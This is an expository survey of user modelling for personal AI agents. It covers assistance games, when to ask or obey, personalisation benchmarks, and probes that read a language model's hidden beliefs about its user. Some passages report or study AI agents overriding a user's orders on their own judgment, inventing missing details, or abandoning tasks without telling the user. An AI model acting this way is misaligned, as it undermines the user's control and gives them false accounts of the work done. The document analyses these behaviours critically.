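The rule takes *p* as given, but in an assistance game the agent has to learn it from the person it is helping. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching the human. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that this person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

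"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that, in a game where only the human knows the reward, the robot can play optimally using just the current state of the world and its belief about the reward. If that belief is exact, the robot can discard the records behind it without playing any worse. A personal agent that stores "the user is vegetarian, 0.8" has a much cruder summary of its records, so the records remain useful.

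People in such a game also have a reason to teach the robot what they value. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, so working alone they would make two paperclips. If the robot assumes they are choosing as they would alone, and at first considered every balance of values equally likely, it will estimate the value of a paperclip at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04, but a robot that expects to be taught can infer that the two are worth about the same. It then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 in total to the person.

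The falafel lunches in the dinner example are ambiguous in the same way as the two paperclips, because a slight preference can produce the same orders as a strict diet. A user with only a slight preference could show this by ordering chicken now and then, but few people choose their lunch to inform an agent.

Early assistance games had only around ten or fewer possible values for what the person wanted. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to conversation. Its agent writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits what the user has said. It then simulates the user's answer to a question, and the correction the user might send if the agent acted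 first.

In a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, this agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, users could correct a wrong answer. The agent then asked fewer questions, and its combined number of questions and corrections fell, while that total rose for all the other methods compared. If corrections take little effort, acting first can be a reasonable way to find out what someone wants.

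Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked less often as their reasoning effort increased. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into better answering the question the model assumed it had been asked. But the experiments used simulated users who were instructed to correct any answer that missed their intent, and a real user may not notice that a correction is needed.

### When to depart from an order

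Suppose an agent is 80% sure its user is vegetarian, and the user tells it to book a steakhouse. The agent might treat the order as a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot in roughly this position. A person who sometimes chooses badly gives the robot orders, and it can either obey or do what it thinks the person would prefer.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that if the robot's model of the person is correct, its best policy does at least as well on average as strict obedience, and does better if the person makes mistakes. The gain can come only from disobeying, because a robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more, but their orders are also weaker evidence of what they want, so the robot takes longer to become useful.

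The result changes when the robot's model of the person's preferences is wrong. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which those preferences depended on 10 features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

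A dinner agent that models the user's diet but not the client's tastes is missing a feature of this kind. The steakhouse order looks like a mistake because nothing in the agent's model explains why a vegetarian would choose a steakhouse. The order makes sense once the model includes the client's tastes. Without them, the agent has no reason to doubt its conclusion, because a mistake by the user is the best explanation its model contains.

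The researchers suggested a way to detect an inadequate model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its own method, after seeing a single order, would have chosen the action the person ordered. With an adequate model, the two should match nearly every time. If they don't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. A personal agent could similarly track how often its user's explicit choices make no sense under its user model.

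Overall, they advised erring on the side of obedience until such models improve. The proofs cover a simple game in which each decision is independent of the others, so they don't establish how often a real agent should overrule its user. The robot in the game also can't ask questions, whereas the dinner agent could say it thought the user was vegetarian and ask them to confirm the steakhouse.

### Whether agents ask in practice

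Most current agents seldom ask for clarification, even when they lack important information. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed the goal, the context or the constraints, or made them vague. They tested five language models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses, including OpenClaw, and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth, NullClaw.

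The effect of incomplete instructions depended on what was missing. A run counted as a success if the agent finished the task without breaking any of its rules. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the goal was missing, success fell to 12.5%. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as with complete instructions, but they broke an omitted rule in every task they finished, so none counted as a success.

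Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run containing a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0 to 3.2% for missing constraints. An agent can tell when its instructions lack a goal, but it may see no reason to ask about a missing constraint.

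Personal agents often break rules they never received, and it is harsh to fail them for that. An agent that knows nothing about its user's diet can book a steakhouse and report that the task is complete. A user model can help an agent recognize that there is something to ask, even if the model holds only a weak belief. If the agent were only 40% sure that the user was vegetarian, it should not book on that basis, but by the earlier numbers a question would be worthwhile at any cost below 2.

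Other tests also show a reluctance to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier work in which ten models asked too little, increasingly so as conversations went on, and in which agents invented missing details instead of requesting them. Such an agent might make up the number of seats for Friday. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents that stopped without acting on vague instructions either asked a question or left the task undone without telling the user what was missing. They almost never refused outright. One model asked three times as often in one harness as in another, possibly because the first gave it a dedicated tool for asking.

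Telling an agent to ask is not enough to fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

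Zhou and Sun (2025), in *The Quest of User-Effective AI Agents*, trained a model with simulated users and rewarded it for finishing the task, for asking useful questions that were easy to answer, and for respecting each user's preferences. On coding tasks, it asked questions about every vague request and 6% of precise ones. When they rewarded only task success, which leaves out the decision rule's *q*, the model increasingly asked questions that were hard to answer, handing the user work it could have done itself.

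### How carefully users check after answering

An answer to an agent's question settles one point, and the user still has to check the rest. The calculation for asking left out this checking. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions affect it. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner, each with a list of firm requirements. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements.

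| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check, although they did not report trusting it more. They also accepted more of its recommendations. Some of this increase was justified, since the recommendations now matched their stated preferences and they had fewer changes to request, but they accepted more wrong recommendations too.

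Participants were especially likely to miss mistakes close to what the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It then recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the deadline was one week. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about. They may have felt that the topic was settled, or stopped reading once they saw their own preference in the text. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

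The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance and put the same kinds of mistakes into both conditions. The results therefore don't show that questions lead to worse decisions overall, because a real assistant should make fewer mistakes once it knows more. The participants also didn't have to live in the apartment or pay for the dinner, and might have checked more carefully if they had.

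Even the participants who answered no questions accepted 39% of the wrong recommendations, which weakens the case for acting first and relying on corrections. A wrong refundable booking costs little only if the user notices it in time. Suppose the dinner agent's user missed 39% of wrong bookings, and each missed one cost 45 because the refund had expired. The average cost of a mistake would rise from 5 to 0.39 × 45 + 0.61 × 5 = 20.6. The threshold for acting would rise from 0.5 to just over 0.8, which is above the agent's confidence, so the agent would have to ask before booking even the refundable table.

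## What user models do to task performance

People often conflate three measures of task performance: task success, fit with the user's preferences, and the effort required of the user. An agent booking dinner succeeds at the task if a valid reservation exists, but it may have picked a steakhouse for a vegetarian, or found the right place only after the user answered six questions. A user model can improve one of these measures while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

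A single score for personalisation can hide differences in what user models do well. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compares two ways of giving a language model the histories of 50 invented people. One method trained a small add-on to the model's weights on each person's history, and the other searched the history for relevant passages. The add-ons scored 47 points higher at matching a person's style, but search scored 90 points higher at declining to answer questions about the person when the history held no answer. A dinner-booking agent that used such an add-on might write to the restaurant in the user's tone but mention an allergy the user doesn't have.

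### What current agents score

Benchmarks for personal agents have begun to score personalisation separately from task completion. In *PersonaLens* (2025), one language model plays the user and another judges the conversation on both. *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity* (2025) introduced ETAPP, which tests whether agents use tools in ways that suit a particular person and anticipate that person's needs. ETAPP involves no back-and-forth with a user, as Li, Chen and colleagues note in *PrefIx* (2026), so it can't measure how much effort a conversation would take.

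Li and colleagues built a benchmark from tool-use tasks with known correct answers and gave each simulated user one of 31 preferences about how the agent should behave, such as how often it should ask for confirmation. They scored the accuracy of the tool calls separately from the user's experience, which a panel of language models rated from 1 to 5. Agents that saw a sample of past interaction and were told to infer preferences from it averaged 3.88 for preference fit, compared with 3.28 for agents given neither the sample nor the instruction. Their ratings for the user's experience were 7.6% higher, and their tool calls were also more accurate. The instruction may account for some of these gains. Efficiency remained the lowest-rated aspect of the experience for all four models.

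*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) focuses on preferences that users imply but don't state. It contains 1,000 invented people and more than 300 kinds of conversation. The leading models of the time struggled with it, and a model with only 4 billion parameters that was trained for this purpose did better than GPT-5. This suggests that using a user model well is a skill somewhat separate from general ability.

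The successor benchmark is closer to what a personal agent does. For *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 users from over a million real social media actions, such as likes and skipped posts, and had GPT-5.5 generate the rest of their data, including messages, chats and calendars. In one type of task, the agent has to notice that a user is about to make a mistake. For example, the user's calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York, but the user is asking a chatbot about train tickets to Newark in New Jersey. Nobody tells the agent to look for a conflict, and in other cases there is no conflict, so it should stay silent.

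| Task (scores in %) | GPT-5.5 reading the full history | GPT-5.5 with a written memory | Claude Opus 4.8 searching the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 53.4 | 49.4 | 53.7 |
| Personalized answer to a question | 46.6 | 57.7 | 48.9 |
| Finding something the user half remembers | 48.8 | 6.2 | 47.8 |
| Warning of a likely mistake | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Staying silent when there is no reason to interrupt | 47.2 | 48.0 | 89.4 |

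Of the eight combinations of model and method, one using Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, but none scored above 12.5% on warnings. The written memory used about 5,000 tokens per request, compared with 417,000 for the full history. The written memory improved ordinary answers but lost most of the details needed to find a particular post. Because all eight combinations had some access to the user's history, their scores reflect how hard the tasks are but don't measure how much the history helped.

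*Why Bother Me Again?* tests agents with and without memory, including newer models such as GPT-5.6-Sol. Agents with file memory chose the user's preferred way of interacting 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for agents without memory, about 50% for those that searched past records and 45.2% for random choice. The searches mostly returned the topics of earlier tasks. In a sample of 334 decisions, only 7 of the searches returned an applicable preference, whereas the files supplied one in 60 of 111 cases. With file memory, the comparatively small Qwen3.8-27B averaged 62.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 58.0%.

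### Less effort for the same success

A user's preferences may affect how an agent should explain the answer to an algebra problem, but not the answer itself. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) tested user models on mathematics and programming problems of this kind. They simulated 60 users with an average of 43 preferences each, such as wanting the answer before the explanation. Each user had 60 sessions of up to ten turns with the agent, and objected when the agent went against a preference.

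Their system, VARS, writes each preference on a card as a condition and an action, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". When a request comes in, it searches the cards, scores the candidates and gives the best three to the language model. Plain retrieval scores a card only by *r*, its relevance to the request. VARS adds a bonus for the user:

score = *r* + *z* · *v*

*v* and *z* are lists of 256 numbers that describe the card and the user, respectively. The bonus is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The user's list combines a long-term part, which lasts across sessions, with a short-term part that resets to zero each session. VARS adjusts both parts according to the user's next message. Words such as "thanks" move *z* toward the cards the agent has just used, and words such as "redo" move it away. If a dinner agent worked this way and its user thanked it for finding a quiet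 table, cards about quiet places would rank higher next time.

| Method | Success | Timeouts | User tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Summary written after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory across sessions | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Full history in the prompt | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Plain retrieval of preferences | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
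| All preferences in the prompt | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

The success rates were close. VARS beat the agent without memory by 0.9 points, and its similar lead over session summaries (a method called reflection) was not statistically significant. The agent's language model had 8 billion parameters, and a record that the user wants every step shown does little to help a small model solve an equation it can't otherwise solve. Users did have less to explain with VARS. They typed 17% less than those whose agent had no memory, or roughly 30 fewer words per session. Compared with session summaries, VARS reduced both typing and timeouts by statistically significant amounts, though the reduction in timeouts was only just significant.

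Most of the drop in timeouts with VARS came from sessions that still failed, but sooner. A session times out when it uses all ten turns without completing the task. Under plain retrieval, 52.0% of sessions succeeded, 44.3% timed out, and 3.7% failed in some other way. With VARS, timeouts fell to 26.4%, but other failures rose to 18.4%. Failing sooner spares the user some waiting but leaves the problem unsolved.

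Hao and colleagues attribute the timeouts under plain retrieval to "preference overload". As the memory grows, searches return more irrelevant cards, and the agent hedges or gives unfocused answers. This is partly because the program that writes the cards catches nearly every real preference, but only 38% of what it extracts is correct. Users of plain retrieval also typed the least, so a low word count does not always indicate a good conversation.

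VARS did not clearly improve preference fit either. Its users objected slightly more often per turn than users of session summaries, but the difference could be due to chance. The lists of numbers also captured little about the users. Users with similar preferences were barely more likely than others to have similar lists (correlation 0.04).

### When the preference decides the right answer

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests such as "my favorite drink", where the correct answer depends only on the user's preference. In these experiments, succeeding at the task therefore means satisfying that preference. In a simulated household, an agent had to fetch or put away items for 40 users. In a simulated shop, it had to choose among three products for 20 users, or buy nothing if none was acceptable. The researchers gave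 the household users unusual preferences so that common sense would not be enough. For example, a user might normally drink black coffee but want herbal tea when drowsy.

The agent PAHF keeps written notes about each user. If the notes don't show how to handle a request, it asks a question before acting. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it, and it revises the notes. The experiment compared this agent with one that could only ask questions, one that learned only from corrections, and one with no memory. Each agent first learned a set of preferences and took a test in which it could neither ask questions nor receive corrections. The users' preferences then changed, and the agents had another round of learning and another test.

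| Correct actions in the tests | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shop, original preferences | Shop, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household setting, PAHF succeeded more than twice as often as an agent without memory on the original preferences. This effect is far larger than the 0.9 points in the mathematics and programming study because the household tasks required knowledge of the user. The preferences were also unusual, which made them harder to guess than those of many real people.

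Outdated notes could be worse than none. After the household preferences changed, the agent that could only ask questions got 35.7% right, compared with 44.8% for the agent without memory. It had stopped asking because its notes seemed to contain the answer already. A dinner agent might likewise fail to ask if its user began eating meat again. In the shop, however, the agent that could only ask still did twice as well as the one without memory.

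Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for using both kinds of feedback. Suppose preferences change at most *K* times over *T* requests. An agent that never learns from corrections can make mistakes in proportion to *T*, because it never finds out that a preference has changed. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one per change, or *K* in total. Questions help with requests that are ambiguous from the start. If a question has *m* possible answers, each ruling out an equal share of the possibilities, then *k* questions reduce the chance of a mistake to at most 1/*m*<sup>*k*</sup>. If the agent asks two such questions, each with three possible answers, about each of 20 ambiguous bookings, it should make about two mistakes or fewer.

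In the tests, PAHF scored only 0.5 to 3.4 points higher than the agent that learned from corrections alone. Its questions helped more at the beginning, when they prevented mistakes that the other agent had to make in order to learn.

### When a user model makes the agent worse

An agent can also use a true and current belief where it doesn't belong, which researchers call over-personalisation. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in cosmetic surgery. Similarly, the dinner agent could tell the restaurant the medical reasons for the user's diet when the restaurant only needs to know about the diet.

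*OP-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks overlooked the problem, so an agent with a strong memory could score well while serving its user badly. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), Feng, Gan and colleagues found that language models commonly apply stored preferences to requests irrationally. Their remedy has the model reason about what the user means by a request and select only the relevant preferences. This resolved 80% of the bad cases they had seen in a large commercial assistant, which suggests that much of the harm comes from how an agent uses its memory rather than from having one.

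The effect of memory varies by model. Jiang and colleagues tested whether agents could answer general questions without bringing in the user's tastes. GPT-5.5 scored 85.2% with the full history, 77.9% with a written memory and 74.9% with Mem0, a commercial memory system. Gemini 3.5 Flash instead improved from 75.1% with the full history to 78.0% with a written memory. On requests where the agent had to avoid mentioning a sensitive event in the user's life, Gemini's score rose from 38.0% to 60.2% with the same change. Perhaps the written memory left out details that the model would otherwise have repeated.

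Agents can also apply a preference from one part of a user's life to another where it doesn't hold. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, a user in a personal session asked the agent to handle one task at a time. The file memory recorded this as a general rule, and the agent then applied it at work, where the user wanted related tasks organized together. For preferences that differed between work and personal life, agents with file memory got both settings right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory. File memory nonetheless raised overall accuracy by 9.6 points.

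User models can also reduce factual accuracy. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) tested three language models on factual questions while adding increasing amounts of a user's history to the prompt. All three models' scores fell steadily as the history grew. A method designed to keep the history from interfering with the facts kept scores nearly constant. An agent checking whether a restaurant's soup contains meat stock needs the menu, and including months of the user's lunch orders in the same prompt may only make its answer less accurate.

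The effect on reasoning is harder to judge. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models open-ended questions with and without a stored fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability. They labeled each step of the written reasoning with the value it appealed to, then compared the sequences of labels. The stored facts shifted the reasoning by a medium to large amount, beyond the shift caused by adding irrelevant wording, even when the final answer remained plausible. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show that the reasoning got worse. But a user who reads only the answer could miss a change in how the model reached it.

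### From simulated users to real ones

Language models played the users in most of these experiments. Hao and colleagues warn that such users may be unrealistically patient or enforce their preferences too mechanically. The four users in *Why Bother Me Again?* are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names changed. Human annotators agreed that 99.3% of a sample of these users' reactions conveyed the intended preference, but the users may still not be typical of people who use personal agents. In *PersonaMem-v3*, each user's record blends the activity of about ten real people, so it doesn't match the life of any one person. For *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), people wrote the profiles and preferences of 56 users because language models alone produced biased and invented material.

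PAHF's simulated users also corrected every mistake, which real people may not do. At the rates Zheng and colleagues measured, people would catch 61% of the agent's mistakes, so the agent would make an average of about 1.6 mistakes for each correction (1/0.61). If it asked two questions first, they would catch only 48%, and the average would rise to 2.1. Asking questions could therefore lead people to correct fewer of the agent's mistakes, and PAHF relies on those corrections. Tests with its simulated users could not show this effect.

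Some findings from simulated users should carry over to real people better than others. An agent can't use a preference that its search fails to return, whether the user is simulated or real. The ranking of memory systems is probably more reliable than their scores. Measures of effort are the least certain, because they depend on how often and how long the simulated user complains.

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tested a model of users' momentary mental load on 32 people as they answered general-knowledge questions. The system estimated the load from mouse movements and skin conductance. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system offered an explanation from a language model. It lowered the threshold if a person got a question wrong without having been offered help, and raised it if they turned help down. In one condition, the researchers deliberately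 mistimed the offers by reversing these adjustments, and in another they made the adjustments random.

| | Well timed | Random | Mistimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Requests for help that the system missed | 21% | 43% | 44% |
| Offers of help accepted, per 20 questions | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Participants also reported less effort when the help was well timed. The researchers describe an improvement of 21%, but that is the difference between 62% and the 41% scored in a round used to calibrate the system. That round always came first, so practice may account for some of the difference. The 7-point gain over random timing is a fairer comparison, though it may come partly from the amount of help, since people accepted more help when it was well timed.

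The method would be hard to transfer to a personal agent because it adjusted its threshold according to whether each answer was correct. An agent that arranges dinner has no set of correct answers to check against.

### Hollan's objection

In *User Modeling and User Interfaces*, Hollan (1990) doubted that user models were worth the effort, arguing that the case for them had little empirical support and depended on solving problems that were then intractable. He thought designers could get some of the same benefits from models of the subject area and the user's task, and from systems that people could tailor themselves. A later survey, *User Modeling* (Kobsa, 1993), included the practical usefulness of user models among its topics.

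The complaint about evidence is weaker now. PAHF's results show that a record of preferences can greatly improve performance on tasks that depend on them, at least with simulated users. In Ning and colleagues' phone tasks, access to past events also helped an agent make choices for its user. On mathematics and programming, however, an agent with no memory did almost as well as one with a learned user model, which is roughly what Hollan would have expected.

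His point about task models also has some merit. The system in Liu and colleagues' experiment estimated mental load partly from whether a question was easy or hard, which is a fact about the task. The researchers describe this as a minor input, but they did not test a system that offered help on every hard question and ignored the user's state. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the sensors added. A task model would also be useful for the dinner booking, since it could specify that a reservation needs a time and a number of seats, whoever the user is.

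The strongest support for tailoring comes from a comparison that *Why Bother Me Again?* includes for another purpose. Agents that were told the user's current preference chose the right setting about 99% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the best memory system. A settings page that the user had filled in correctly would supply the same information, but it would not guarantee the right behavior. For the five settings that agents found hardest to carry out, such as keeping replies terse, the share of satisfactory replies rose only from 24% to 59%.

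Filling in the page and keeping it up to date also take effort, which user models are supposed to reduce. Five of each user's settings in that benchmark changed within four months. For something as stable as a diet, the effort is small, and one entry from the user would be better evidence than months of lunch orders. But the dinner agent's user is unlikely to list every restaurant they have enjoyed, and the agent could find most of those in past bookings.

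## Beliefs about the user hidden inside the language model

Even if the dinner agent's user filled in a settings page and deleted everything else the agent had stored, the agent would still make assumptions about them, because its language model infers things about the user from each request. Someone who asks for a "five-star" restaurant unintentionally reveals something about their budget. In experiments described in *What gives you away*, adding a luxury word like this to a message changed a language model's estimate of the user's social and economic status in 6 of 10 cases. Adding a budget word such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16.

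A latent user model consists of conclusions about the user that exist only in the language model's internal activity. They don't appear in the user's profile, and deleting the profile doesn't remove them, because the language model can form them again from the next message. "Belief" is a loose word for such a conclusion. Here it means a state inside the language model that predicts how the model will treat the user, and it doesn't imply conscious thought.

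These inferences can be useful. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the language model assumes the user is French, it gives the rate against the euro. That is convenient for someone who lives in Paris but wrong for a tourist from Toronto, and neither user learns what the model assumed.

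### Internal activity and probes

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers (2,880 in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS). The network's layers revise these lists, called the model's internal activity, in turn, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The last layer's numbers determine which token comes next. The numbers have no labels, so nobody can simply look up "vegetarian" among them.

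A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one attribute from these numbers. To build one for diet, researchers would collect conversations with users whose diets they knew, record the activity at one layer in each conversation, and fit a weight for every number. The probe then works like this:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Here *h* is the recorded activity, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A score of 1.4 gives a probability of about 0.8. That would be the probe's confidence in its reading, which is not the same as the agent's confidence that the user is vegetarian.

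Researchers can also use the weights to change the reading, which is called steering. Adding a multiple of *w* to *h* raises the score and makes the activity look more like that of a conversation with a vegetarian, without changing any words in the conversation.

### Testing a reading with a driving licence

An accurate probe does not show that the language model uses the information it detects. Choi and colleagues at the AI research lab Transluce therefore set two tests for any claim to have found a latent user model. Both rely on the revealed belief, which is the language model's assumption about the user, as inferred from its answers to follow-up requests.

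A user might mention the Shibuya Crossing and later ask where to renew a driving licence. If the language model directs them to a renewal centre in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that they live in Japan, even if they are actually visiting from Chicago. The tests compare a reading with the language model's behavior, so it doesn't matter whether the belief is true.

The consistency test checks whether the probe's reading matches the revealed belief. A researcher records the model's internal activity during the message about the crossing and applies the probe, which should give "Japan". For the control test, the researcher changes the activity until the probe gives "France" and asks about the licence again. The answer should now name a French office. If it still names Tokyo, the probe had picked up information about Japan that did not affect the answer, perhaps only that a Japanese place name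 appeared in the text.

The same tests would work for the dinner agent. A follow-up request such as "What should I cook tonight?" could reveal a belief about the user's diet. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that the researcher had found the language model's one true representation of the user, and Choi and colleagues doubt that one is always well defined. They settle for readings that predict behavior, including behavior after someone has changed the activity.

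### Transluce's decoder

To collect revealed beliefs at scale, the Transluce team listed 80 attributes, each with between 3 and 20 possible values. For each value, they generated hidden instructions that revealed it, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", and paired these with requests whose answers depended on the attribute, such as what to wear to a friend's wedding. The language model under study wrote two answers to each request. GPT-4.1-mini then judged which value each answer assumed, choosing from a shuffled list that included "none of the above". The team averaged these judgments to get a probability for each value.

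The researchers kept a pair only if the intended value was the most probable one and the hidden instruction had raised its probability. The second condition matters because language models have defaults. For example, they tend to assume that a user is from the United States when they have no evidence of the user's country. About 79,000 of 399,000 pairs met both conditions for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and about 110,000 of 422,000 did for the 70-billion-parameter version. The training data therefore came from the minority of cases in which the language model's belief was clear.

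The team used these pairs to train a decoder, a copy of the language model that answers questions about internal activity. The decoder receives the activity recorded during the user's request, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" It never receives the activity from the hidden instruction, so it can't copy the answer from there. Unlike a probe, which reads only the attribute it was built for, a decoder can also be asked about new attributes. In most tests, decoders trained without examples of gender and five other attributes read them about as well as asking the language model directly did.

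The researchers took real conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between people and chatbots in which the people also answered a survey about themselves. It was hard to find follow-up requests that worked on these conversations. When the researchers asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation contained. Requests for a biography and an obituary worked better, but only for gender and only with the smaller language model. The researchers kept the conversations in which both requests revealed the same gender.

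The decoder named the gender the user had given in the survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the language model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on the survey answers did. A user who wants to know what an agent assumes about them would therefore learn less from a probe trained to predict their actual characteristics, which is how most researchers have trained theirs.

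A five-point lead over simply asking the model is small, and asking worked well for most attributes other than gender. Asking worked much worse with the larger language model. On gender in PRISM, the decoder for that model scored 47%, while an open question scored 26% and a multiple-choice question 6%. Refusals may explain part of this gap, since many language models decline to guess a user's gender. Choi and colleagues suspect that asking will become less reliable as models become more capable. However, the decoder's 47% did not make it a dependable guide to the user's gender either, and the researchers had no revealed beliefs from the larger model on these chats to compare it with.

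The control test adjusted the language model's internal activity in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, then checked how the model behaved. Adjustments based on a decoder that read every layer could change the model's behavior for most pairs of values. A decoder that read only a middle layer was equally accurate, but changing its readings had much less effect on what the model wrote. A developer who ran only the consistency test would have rated the two decoders about equally.

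The team also found small groups of neurons linked to particular countries, with 14 neurons for France and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the French group made the language model more likely to write "France" in a user's biography, and the decoder's readings changed to match, although the decoder had never been trained on such changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same approach to study how a remark about lifting heavy weights at the gym leads the language model to state a gender. Its examples force the model to state one, so they can help locate the inference but can't show how often the model makes it unprompted.

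### From a cue to different advice

Users need to know whether a language model's hidden beliefs about them change the answers they get. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, studied this with causal mediation analysis, which splits the path from a cue to an answer into two steps. They first used probes to measure how much a user's attributes changed the model's internal activity. They then changed that activity directly, kept the request the same, and measured how much the answer changed.

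Chen and colleagues found directions in the internal activity of several open chatbots that correspond to the user's age, gender, education level and social status. They used conversations in which ChatGPT and Llama played users who differed in these attributes. Across 120 requests, steering the activity along these directions had the same effects on the answers as telling the language model the user's attributes. When the researchers gradually raised the reading for social status, the prices of the items the model suggested shifted step by step. An agent that worked this way could choose a more expensive restaurant for Friday because of how its user writes. The team also built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows the readings to users.

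Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, studied how little it takes to trigger such an inference. They trained probes for gender, race and class on four open models with between 1 and 24 billion parameters. In the 2,500 training prompts, users described themselves explicitly and also mentioned someone who differed from them, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". The probes therefore had to distinguish the user from other people mentioned in the conversation, just as the dinner agent has to distinguish its user's diet from the client's.

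The researchers then applied the probes to users who had mentioned only a name, a job or something they liked.

| What the user mentioned | What the readings were compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Typical gender of the name in US census records | In Magistral, the probe ranked a female name above a male one 99% of the time |
| Job | Share of women in that job in the US | Rank correlation of 0.87 in Qwen, 0.82 in GPT-OSS and 0.79 in Magistral |
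| Job | Hourly wages in the US | Rank correlation of 0.70 in GPT-OSS, 0.43 in Magistral and 0.40 in Qwen |
| Foods, sports, vehicles and similar items | Stereotypes reported by 398 Americans | GPT-OSS put 80% of pairs in the same order for gender and race, and 68% for class |

GPT-OSS placed beer, hamburgers and steak toward the male end of its gender scale and pastry and salad toward the female end. An agent running on it that collected months of meatless lunch orders might therefore pick up a hint about its user's gender as well as their diet. No profile field would record the hint, and the user would have no reason to suspect that their lunch orders had supplied it.

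The associations probably come from the models' training text. In the public training data of OLMo, one of the four models, the share of women among people doing a given job correlated strongly (0.80) with OLMo's reading for that job. Steering showed that these readings could also affect the models' answers. For instance, when the researchers pushed the activity along the class direction, the models' guesses about where the user lived shifted between the South Bronx and Manhattan.

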